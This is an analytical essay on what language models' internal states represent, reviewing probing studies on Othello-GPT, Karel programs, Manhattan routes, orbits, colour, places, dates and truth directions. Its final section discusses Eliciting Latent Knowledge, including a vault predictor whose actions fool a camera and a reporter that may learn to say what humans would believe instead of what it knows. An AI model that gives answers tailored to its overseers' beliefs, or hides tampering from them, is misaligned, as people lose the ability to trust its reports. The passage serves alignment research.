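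Adding the vectors for "mine" and "yours" to the states changed a disc's colour as effectively as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. The new labels suit the game because its rules treat both colours alike, so one rule about "mine" and "yours" replaces two about black and white. Labels that seem natural to people, such as black and white, can make a simple code hard to find, as one would expect from Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion about alien contents.

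### Programs and the work of the probe

The probes with an extra layer may have done some of the computation themselves. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

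Jin and Rinard trained a model on 500,000 texts. Each contained five pairs of grids showing a robot's surroundings, followed by a program that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. The texts never showed the intermediate grids, so Jin and Rinard looked for those in the model's states. As the model wrote each command, they used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe with one hidden layer scored an average of 79.1% across the three.

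Jin and Rinard tested whether the states contained only a list of the commands so far, with the probe learning to carry them out. They kept the same states but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would have gone under the new meanings. If the states held only a list of commands, the new probes should have scored as well as the original. But the score fell to 76.7% after the swap and to 66.7% when every meaning changed.

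The drop after the swap is small, but Jin and Rinard point out that swapping left and right mostly reflects the robot's path, so a probe could find the original path in the states and reverse it. The results from more flexible probes are a bigger reason for caution. Probes with two hidden layers scored 82.3% for the real meanings and still scored 76.1% when every command had a new one, so a strong enough probe can supply much of the meaning itself. The experiment shows that the states fit the real meanings better, but not that most of the score comes from the model. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the states to see whether the model would write different programs. Their evidence that the model uses this information is that the probes' scores rose along with the share of correct programs in the second half of training.

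### Routes through Manhattan

A model can almost always choose legal moves without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the grid is full. A model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because every column nearly always has room.

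The researchers therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after the first sequence. The model failed if, after the second sequence, it gave any token in those continuations a probability below 1%. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different situations. One of its scores, recall, considers the continuations that are possible in only one of the two situations and measures the share that the model correctly allows in that situation but not in the other.

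The researchers applied the tests to models trained on directions through Manhattan. Each text gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions from one intersection to the next. They computed the routes from a street map with 4,580 intersections. Some routes were shortest paths, some were shortest paths after the distances were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and some were random walks.

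On the usual measures all three models did very well. Their next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places. The stricter tests gave very different results, both for these models and for the two versions of Othello-GPT:

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
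|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Manhattan, altered distances | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

For the last column, the researchers added detours by giving each of the model's choices a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. Without detours, every model produced valid routes or games at least 96% of the time.

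The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes were therefore not just random errors in using a correct map.

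The compression test bears on Dretske's rule that a state is about a thing only if different ways of detecting that thing lead to the same state. Two sets of directions that end at the same corner ought to leave the model in the same state. If the model continues them differently, it may have no single state for that corner, even though a probe can identify the corner from the model's states. The Othello model trained on random games passes this test, since it nearly always allows the same continuations after different openings that reach the same position.

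Models trained on random games and walks may have done better because these reach many situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid. There was also much more random data, with 91 million random walks compared to 2.9 million shortest paths. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on 31 million routes with altered distances did about as badly as the one trained on shortest paths.

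### Orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a model to predict the next coordinates. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

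F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1% of the points. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. They had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was one, which removes the masses, so the model only needed to learn how the force changes with the planet's position. A simple method that was given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same examples.

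The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't contain the distance.

This counts against Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality. It has less bearing on what the model's states are about, because even a perfect predictor wouldn't need a state that represents the force. The planets' positions are in the text, and Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses before anyone had a law of gravity. But Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on simple functions of positions, velocities and masses. It often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones, so it wasn't relying on those quantities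 when it learned the new tasks.

The result may depend on the design of the network. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity with a network that had his laws of motion built in, as Vafa and colleagues mention. *From Kepler to Newton*, cited in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), argues that inductive biases, a network's tendencies to generalise in some ways and not others, guide the world models that transformers learn.

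### A board or a collection of local rules

Later research on Othello has produced evidence both that the model tracks the board and that it relies on shortcuts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. Their unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that the models had learned very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that the model first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a convincing case of an internal model of something external.

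But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the model often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can first be read correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because the remaining empty tiles are increasingly likely to be legal moves. The board still matters late in the game, since editing the model's internal board then changed its predictions almost as reliably as before. According to Vafa and colleagues, the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* concluded that the model's computations consist of many such rules rather than a coherent world model.

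Vafa and colleagues' own Othello experiment supports the sceptics. They randomly labelled Othello positions 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on 100 labelled examples at a time and tested them on other openings. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for different openings that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

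The researchers suggest that the models group positions by their legal moves. The models gave more similar answers for two different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. A model fine-tuned to write out the whole board often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits the view that training keeps only what helps with prediction.

However, the paper gives the models' share of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. If the lower figure is right, these models had learned Othello much less well than Li and colleagues' model, which made one illegal prediction in 10,000. The experiment also measures what a model learns from new examples, so it could miss board states that the model uses to predict moves but not to learn arbitrary labels.

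Using local rules is also compatible with representing the board. One local rule is that an empty tile is legal if the next disc in some direction is the opponent's and the one after it is the player's own. To apply it, the model has to represent what is on those tiles. A separate rule for every sequence of moves, with nothing in common between sequences that reach the same position, would be evidence against a board representation. The compression score of 98% and the edits to single tiles make that unlikely for the model trained on random games. That model probably has a state for each tile, which it uses for most of its predictions along with some shortcuts.

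### Whether the board belongs to the text

Even if Othello-GPT has internal states that correspond to the tiles, those states may be about the text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the moves and the rules together determine exactly one position at every step. Li and colleagues chose the board as a target for their probes partly because a simple program can compute it from the moves. Someone who thinks the states are about text can therefore say that the position is a property of the move list, much as having a singular or plural subject is a property of a sentence.

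One reply is that the moves alone don't determine the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines each game in a family by its starting position, its rule for legal moves and its rule for updating the board, and treats the position as a function of both the moves and the game. In ordinary Othello, the board has four black discs and one white disc after the first move. If trapped discs didn't change colour, it would have three black and two white after the same move. No single list of moves contains the rules, so the model must have learned something from the games as a whole.

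That is a good argument against identifying the board with the tokens in one list. But the text view can include regularities across the whole training text, and the rules of the game are such regularities. These games also have no cases like the burst main, the lie or the missed flood, because the moves always imply the real position.

A computer generated the random games without a physical board, yet the version of the model trained on them has the clearest board states. If those states are about a position, that position is abstract or existed only in the computer's calculations. Philosophers who cite Othello-GPT as evidence of states about the world therefore have to count such positions as part of the world.

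Random games also create a problem for the view that the states are about writers, because they have no players with plans or beliefs for the states to be about. "Mine" and "yours" here only mark whose turn it is and don't imply a player's point of view.

The other experiments have similar limits. The commands and the starting grid determine where the Karel robot is, and the starting point and the directions determine the current intersection. Manhattan exists outside the text, but Vafa and colleagues computed the routes from a digital map. If that map had included a street that had since closed, the models would have learned to include it in routes. The reconstructed map is incoherent, but this doesn't prove that the states are about text. A representation can be badly wrong and still be about something real, as an old chart of the Atlantic with imaginary islands is still about the Atlantic.

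The results count against a narrow version of the text view, that the states only record which tokens tend to occur together. A list of moves doesn't label discs "mine" or "yours", and a disc can change colour long after the token that placed it. Intervening on the internal states also changed the predictions in line with the rules of the game.

### A world that the text does not determine

A better experiment would use a world that can differ from what the text implies. Suppose a scribe records real Othello games and gets 5% of the moves wrong. The players carry on from the real position, so after a mistake the record implies a different board from the one on the table. In games of 60 moves, only about 5% of the records would contain no mistakes (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

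Two kinds of mistake would separate all three candidates. The scribe could see the wrong tile, so that his record matches his belief but not the board, or he could see the right tile and write the wrong one, so that his belief matches the board but not his record. Tracking the difference would also have to help the model predict the text. For example, the scribe could add comments based on what he believes the position is, while a machine prints the true number of black discs every ten moves. A good predictor would then have to track his belief and the real position separately, as with the reporter and the river gauge.

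The researchers would know the scribe's record, his belief and the real board, so they could probe for each. They could then edit the state that matched the real board and see what changed. If the edit changed the predicted counts but not the predicted comments, that state would be unlikely to be about the scribe's belief or the position his record implies. Someone who thinks the states are about text could still call it a summary of the counts and moves likely to come next. As with the weather and the bulletin, a program that faked the whole game could produce the same text.

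## Evidence from models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have compared the internal states of models trained on ordinary text with measurements of things the text describes, such as how colours look, where cities are and when famous people died. To separate what is true from what is likely to be written or what a speaker believes, they have also tested these states with sentences that are true but improbable as text, or false but believed by a speaker.

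### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared models' internal states for 18 common colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They placed each word at the average position of the samples given that name in an earlier survey, in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They took the internal states from three models, none of which is strictly a next-token predictor. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that have been replaced.

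For each model, the researchers ranked the pairs of colour words by how similar the model's states for the two words were, and compared this ranking with the one from CIELAB. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With the words in simple fixed sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" included "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange".

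Much simpler methods came close to this. Vectors of each colour word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the words up to three places away scored 0.17. FastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever the context, scored 0.23, more than BERT's average of 0.19 across its layers. On a second test, which mapped the vectors onto CIELAB coordinates, BERT scored 0.76 and the PMI vectors scored 0.70 to 0.72. So the larger models add something, but most of the match can be recovered from which words occur together.

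The result therefore doesn't favour the view that the model's internal states are about the world over the view that they are about text. They could also be about the writer, because CIELAB describes how colours look to people and not the physics of light. Abdou and colleagues found a better match for warm colours than for cool ones, and they connect this with earlier evidence that people communicate about warm colours more efficiently. If that is the explanation, how people talk about colour helped to shape the match.

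Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied existing next-token predictors, Llama-2 and Pythia, and trained only linear probes on their internal states. Williams is therefore mistaken in describing them as training models on a tailored set of texts about events and landmarks. They gave a model a name, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and recorded its state at the last token. A probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of the place, or the date of the person's death. They did the same for the release dates of songs, films and books and the publication dates of headlines.

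A probe could score well even if the model's internal states recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training labels where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes without any examples from one block, such as a country, state or century, and tested them on that block. For each place or event tested, their error measure is the share of other places or events whose predictions are closer to the right answer than its own prediction. Random guessing gives 0.5.

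| What the probe predicts | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Error, 70B, block included | Error, 70B, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
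| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Leaving a block of data out of the probe's training hardly affected its predictions of dates. When the block was a country, the probe put places there in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They accept that the model's internal states could still record which regions a place belongs to, if those regions don't follow national borders.

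A map in a model's internal states needn't be about real places, because text can encode the layout of places that don't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that recovered rough positions of cities from word statistics, and a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh which found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. For real cities, the text, the beliefs of the people who write about them and the cities' true positions nearly always agree. The probes are evidence against the idea that a model stores only isolated pairs of words, but they don't show which of the three the model's states are about.

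### Sensitivity and success

Williams argues that a structural match is not enough for content, because such matches are very common. He requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal structure, and that the system's success depend on how well that structure matches what it is supposed to represent.

Each condition excludes some accidental matches. Slight differences in colour among someone's neurons might happen to match something in her surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

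Probes alone can't establish either condition, but Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on single neurons. They had Llama-2-7B predict when a famous song, film or book was written, and fixed one time-sensitive neuron at various values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. When they switched off a place-sensitive neuron, the model's loss rose sharply on some predictions, such as "Europe" in a passage calling a town "one of the oldest cities in Europe".

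These neurons meet the sensitivity condition. The rise in loss is also relevant to success, because predicting text is the task at which a pre-trained model succeeds or fails. But the rise shows only that the neuron helps with prediction. It could help because its activity matches where places are, or because it matches the words people use about them.

Williams discusses an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) that changed how closely models' internal states matched the world. The researchers adjusted the states for city names in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo so that the coordinates a probe read from them were closer to the cities' real coordinates or further away. Moving them further away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. This falls short of the experiment Williams proposes, because the researchers scored true answers instead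 of probable ones and didn't compare the effect with that of changing how closely the states matched word statistics.

### The capital-city vector

Williams's main example of sensitivity comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI, one question about a capital with its answer and then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they translated the model's state into the word it made most likely. At layer 18, this word was "Poland". In layer 19, one component of the network added a vector to the state, and the word became "Warsaw".

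Merullo and colleagues then inserted the vector into a different text, a repeated string of words such as "table mug free China". Nothing in the string was about capitals, but the vector made "Beijing" the model's top prediction. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases and rose on average from about tenth place to third. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, especially countries that people seldom write about.

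Williams speculates that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" in its space of states and applies the same step to "Poland". If so, its processing is sensitive to a relation between states that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

The success condition is harder to meet, because the cities that are capitals are mostly the ones that texts call capitals. Merullo and colleagues found the same mechanism when the model changed a word to upper case, where the inserted vector produced the right form 53.5% of the time. How to write a word in upper case is a fact about text. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) similarly tests the step from "Indonesia" to "Jakarta" alongside the step from "ostrich" to "P", the letter after its initial. A model can evidently use one kind of operation for facts about both spelling and countries, so we can't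 tell from the operation alone whether an internal state is about text or about the world.

Australia and Nigeria would be more informative tests, because texts may mention another city in each country more often than its capital. If the vector still produced the capital, simple counts of neighbouring words couldn't explain its success, though the beliefs of writers who know the capitals still could.

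### Structure shared with image models

The same question about success applies to Søgaard's evidence that language models' vectors can be mapped onto those of image models. Since images aren't text, the match suggests both kinds of model have picked up structure from the things people photograph and describe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats structural matches, including the one for colour, as evidence that language models represent the world.

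However, the world could produce the match between text and image models even if the text model's states are not about the world. If words about similar things occur in similar contexts, a model that tracked only those contexts would develop a structure like an image model's, and its success at prediction would depend on the contexts alone. Part of the shared structure could also come from human interests, because people often choose what to photograph for the same reasons they choose what to write about.

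The explanations make different predictions when writers mention things out of proportion to how common they are. Suppose writers mention black sheep more often than white ones because a white sheep isn't worth remarking on. Simple word counts would put "sheep" nearer to "black", while a model trained on photographs of flocks would put sheep nearer to white. If a text-only model also put sheep nearer to white, that would be evidence against the explanation based on simple word counts. The model's states could still be about the writers rather than the sheep, since writers know that most sheep are white.

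### True but improbable sentences

Truth can be tested more directly, because a true sentence can be improbable and a false one probable. Several groups have trained probes to predict from a model's states whether a statement is true. They have also looked for a truth direction, a single direction in the space of states that separates true statements from false ones.

Early probes failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell and applied them to LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects, such as animals and cities, correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements as true or false. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions of some of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

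A probe unaffected by "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so an accuracy of 81% on the original statements would become 19% on their negations. The actual figures suggest that "not" affected the probes only weakly. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found some other feature that usually accompanies truth. That feature might be whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't". These results therefore support the text view, although the model could have had an internal state that tracked truth better and that the probes missed.

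Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for an internal state that tracks truth in Llama-2 models, using simple statements and their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigned it was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations. For statements translating Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 for their negations.

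They also built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no facts, each ending in the token that a model ranked either first or hundredth in likelihood. Probes trained on this set learned to detect likely text, and did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets where the false statements tend to be more likely text. In the two larger models, by contrast, probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations, even though the comparisons and the translations have almost no words in common.

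To test whether the models used the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark showed them a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and had them label another. They shifted the state for a false statement along the direction and calculated

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the shift raises D for the false ones to 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4, or 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

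In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used a direction taken from the city statements and their negations to shift false translations toward true, with an effect of 0.85, and true ones toward false, with an effect of 0.97. The direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark can't fully explain why the likely-text direction worked so well, though truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the translations they used.

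The experiments are good evidence that the states don't track only how probable a sentence is. A defender of the text view can answer that the states track whether the training text as a whole supports a statement. That text supports "Paris is in France" and so counts against "Paris is not in France", however probable the words are. The results fit the writer view equally well, because people who write about Paris know where it is. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because they chose uncontroversial statements.

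### Truth according to the training text

Later work also considers the text view's answer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth in earlier studies as consistency with most examples in the training data. A state that tracked truth in this sense would represent a falsehood as true if most texts affirmed it. The paper also finds that a truth dimension independent of particular words can emerge with enough training, though more slowly. Truth directions therefore can't all be detectors of a reliable-sounding style, but a state that doesn't depend on style can still follow what most texts affirm.

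Common misconceptions that experts reject would be a better test than uncontroversial statements of whether a probe's direction tracks truth or what most texts say. If a probe trained on simple facts classified such a misconception as false, its direction wouldn't be tracking what most texts say, though it might still track what experts write. Joshi and colleagues' probes on misconceptions don't answer this, because they predicted whether the model's own answer would be true, not whether a given statement was true.

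Another approach is to change the text while the world stays the same. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment on models fine-tuned on texts about rival "worlds". The researchers found a truth direction in the original Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. In 15 models, it still scored a random true statement above a random false one between 94% and nearly 100% of the time. It was less reliable with a strict threshold that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, typically recognising half of the true ones.

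The researchers next negated claims from four of the worlds. The score fell for claims from the world that a model had learned from its texts and rose for claims from the three rival worlds. This happened in all 12 cases they could test. The direction that identified true statements about cities therefore also classified claims from a model's own world as true and claims from the rival worlds as false. Familiarity with the wording alone wouldn't explain why negation reversed the scores.

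This is strong evidence that such a state follows the training text when texts disagree, but it doesn't show that the state is about text. Two historians who had read conflicting accounts of a battle would hold different beliefs, and both beliefs would be about the battle. Someone who thinks the models' states are about the world can say the same of the models, and add that most of the models are mistaken. The experiment does show that a truth direction can depart from the facts when the training texts do.

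Facts that change after training, as in Williams's story about Warsaw, can't provide a similar test, because on every view a model with fixed weights will process the outdated sentence exactly as before.

Agreement between models is also inconclusive. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that models represent truth along more than one direction, with separate axes for different categories of fact. The arrangement of these axes was similar in 14 models. All 91 pairwise comparisons were positive, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. The arrangement was absent at the layer where tokens first become vectors. Two models trained from scratch fitted the shared pattern better than models trained to copy a larger one, so copying from a common teacher doesn't explain it. But different models train on many of the same texts, by the same writers and about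 the same world, and any of the three could explain the similarity.

### Role play and false belief

In fiction, what a passage presents as true can differ from what is actually true, so a model's internal state about a real river shouldn't change when a character in a novel says the river has flooded.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed written conversations to a Gemma model that had not produced them, and tracked directions in its representations that separate factual answers from false ones. In one conversation, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The representations for generic questions stayed roughly the same over this role play, but others changed dramatically.

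Nothing about chakras had changed in the meantime, so the states that shifted are more likely to be about what holds in the conversation, or what the current speaker would affirm, than about what is true. The stable answers to generic questions don't establish that there is a separate record of real facts. A character who claims to be a god could still agree that Paris is in France, so a state that represents the speaker's view would also be stable on those questions.

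Dividing statements into true and false may be too crude for fiction, since a model might represent a sentence from a novel as neither true nor false of the real world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes, which could help with such sentences.

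Tests in which a speaker has a false belief separate the writer's beliefs from the facts more cleanly. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) starts from Moore's paradox, which is that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds odd even though both halves could be true. The researchers described 12 situations involving a speaker called Robin and a skywalk, varying whether the skywalk was safe, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. They then asked models what she might say in each.

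If Robin said whatever was true, she could say that a safe skywalk was safe even when she had no evidence and didn't believe it. None of the models accepted her saying this, but they allowed her to say that the skywalk wasn't safe when she believed so against her evidence. Overall, K2 7B answering without reasoning was the only model whose answers best fit a speaker who says anything true.

The models' answers depended on what Robin believed, so their states must carry information about her belief as well as about the skywalk. This is evidence against the claim that a model can't distinguish a belief from the fact it concerns. It also supports the writer view's premise that a model predicts what people say from what they believe. But the models, which include Anthropic's chatbot Haiku, were tested by asking them questions. Their answers don't show which state carries which information, or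 whether pre-training alone produced it.

Researchers could use probes and interventions to look for the separate states in such stories. Suppose they found one state that matched the skywalk's condition and another that matched Robin's belief, and edited only the first from "safe" to "unsafe". If the model then predicted that the skywalk would collapse under her, but still predicted that she would call it safe, the edited state would be about the skywalk in the story, not her belief.

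## Whether a model reports what is so or what a human would say

A model might have one state for the skywalk's condition and another for Robin's belief about it. Someone who asks whether the skywalk is safe wants to know about its condition, but training could produce answers based on the state for what a person would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could happen and why it would be hard to prevent. The title refers to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

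### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor receives the camera's images so far and a sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A program then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated to follow, so people judge them by the video. If a sequence would let a thief take the diamond and leave a false image in front of the camera, the predicted video would still look good.

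Christiano and colleagues argue that if a predictor foresees the false image, it must in some sense know about the tampering. They consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People answer these questions in simple cases, where they can tell what happened, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers.

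This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as the answer.

| What happens | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | yes | yes | yes |
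| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false image | yes | no | yes |
| The diamond stays, but glare makes the stand look empty | no | yes | no |

A direct translator reports what the model's internal states represent, while a human simulator reports what a person would say. If people are right in every training case, the two have the same loss, so the training answers don't favour the direct translator. Predictable mistakes favour the human simulator. If glare leads people to give 100 wrong answers out of 10,000, the human simulator reproduces all 100 and has a lower loss than the direct translator, which gives the correct answers. Raters' errors could have the same effect in preference training.

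### What the predictor has to know

In the vault example, the video takes the place of the text in the flood example, the diamond that of the river, and a person's belief about the diamond that of the reporter's belief about the flood. In both examples, training corrects the predictor only against the video or the text. Christiano and colleagues grant that the predictor may track the diamond and ask which of the predictor's states the model's reporter uses, rather than what makes a state about the diamond. The model's reporter could therefore fail even if the predictor's states are about the world.

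They do list signs that a model knows something. One is that some feature of its computation correlates robustly with the fact, and this correlation helps the model achieve a lower loss. This is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, and it leaves the same distality problem unsolved.

A predictor needs to keep track of a theft only if the theft changes the probabilities of future images. Suppose the false image is perfect and lasts forever. Vaults with and without the diamond then lead to the same future images, so even a perfect predictor can treat them as one case. If the thief instead used a screen that later tears in 5% of cases, the predictor would have to distinguish the two vaults to give the tear the right probability. Even with a perfect fake, the predictor could plausibly represent the theft while working out that the actions produce a fake, but the loss doesn't guarantee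 it.

A language model trained to answer questions can learn to simulate a human more easily than the vault's reporter can. The reporter has to learn from people's answers how they interpret videos, whereas the language model has already been trained to predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues worry that as such models improve, it will become less clear whether they are saying what they know or predicting what a human would say.

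The reporter's answers also raise a distality problem. On a teleosemantic theory, training selects "yes" for matching people's answers. In the training cases, "yes" matches those answers when the diamond is there, but also when a person would think it is there. If "yes" is about what a person would think, the human simulator makes no mistake when it says "yes" after the thief deceives the camera. It is right that a person would think the diamond is there, although the question was whether the diamond is there.

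### Training cases that people find harder

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can conceive of a case in which it fails. To make the cases precise, they suppose the predictor and people both make inferences with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A direct translator calculates the value of the people's variable from the predictor's variables.

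One proposal is to train the reporter on cases that fool an onlooker. A person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then supplies the answers herself. Suppose she exploits one of 100 flaws in the camera's software. An onlooker who thinks of three other flaws won't notice, so a reporter that imitates him will give the wrong answer. But a reporter could imitate a more thorough person who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would do as well in training as a direct translator, but would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

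AI assistants could first help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may find ways to predict the video that people and their assistants couldn't discover with a similar amount of computing. People could instead adopt whatever network of variables predicts best, but that network might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case they wouldn't know how to use it to answer the question. This problem, called an ontology mismatch, is a practical consequence of the alien contents that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, because a predictor's states could be about the world and still be very hard to translate.

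*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two general results about training that depends only on an agent's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the best possible score from the evaluator simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label all the code in the training set as working or faulty, but miss subtle faults that someone planted elsewhere to fool him.

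The result about perfect evaluators is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training with them can't guarantee an honest agent, but it leaves open whether training could produce one and how likely that is. Gradient descent often favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The proofs also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so they don't cover the ontology mismatch.

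### Penalties on the reporter

If the answers can't distinguish the two reporters, developers could add a penalty that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. When two reporters give the same answers in training, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total.

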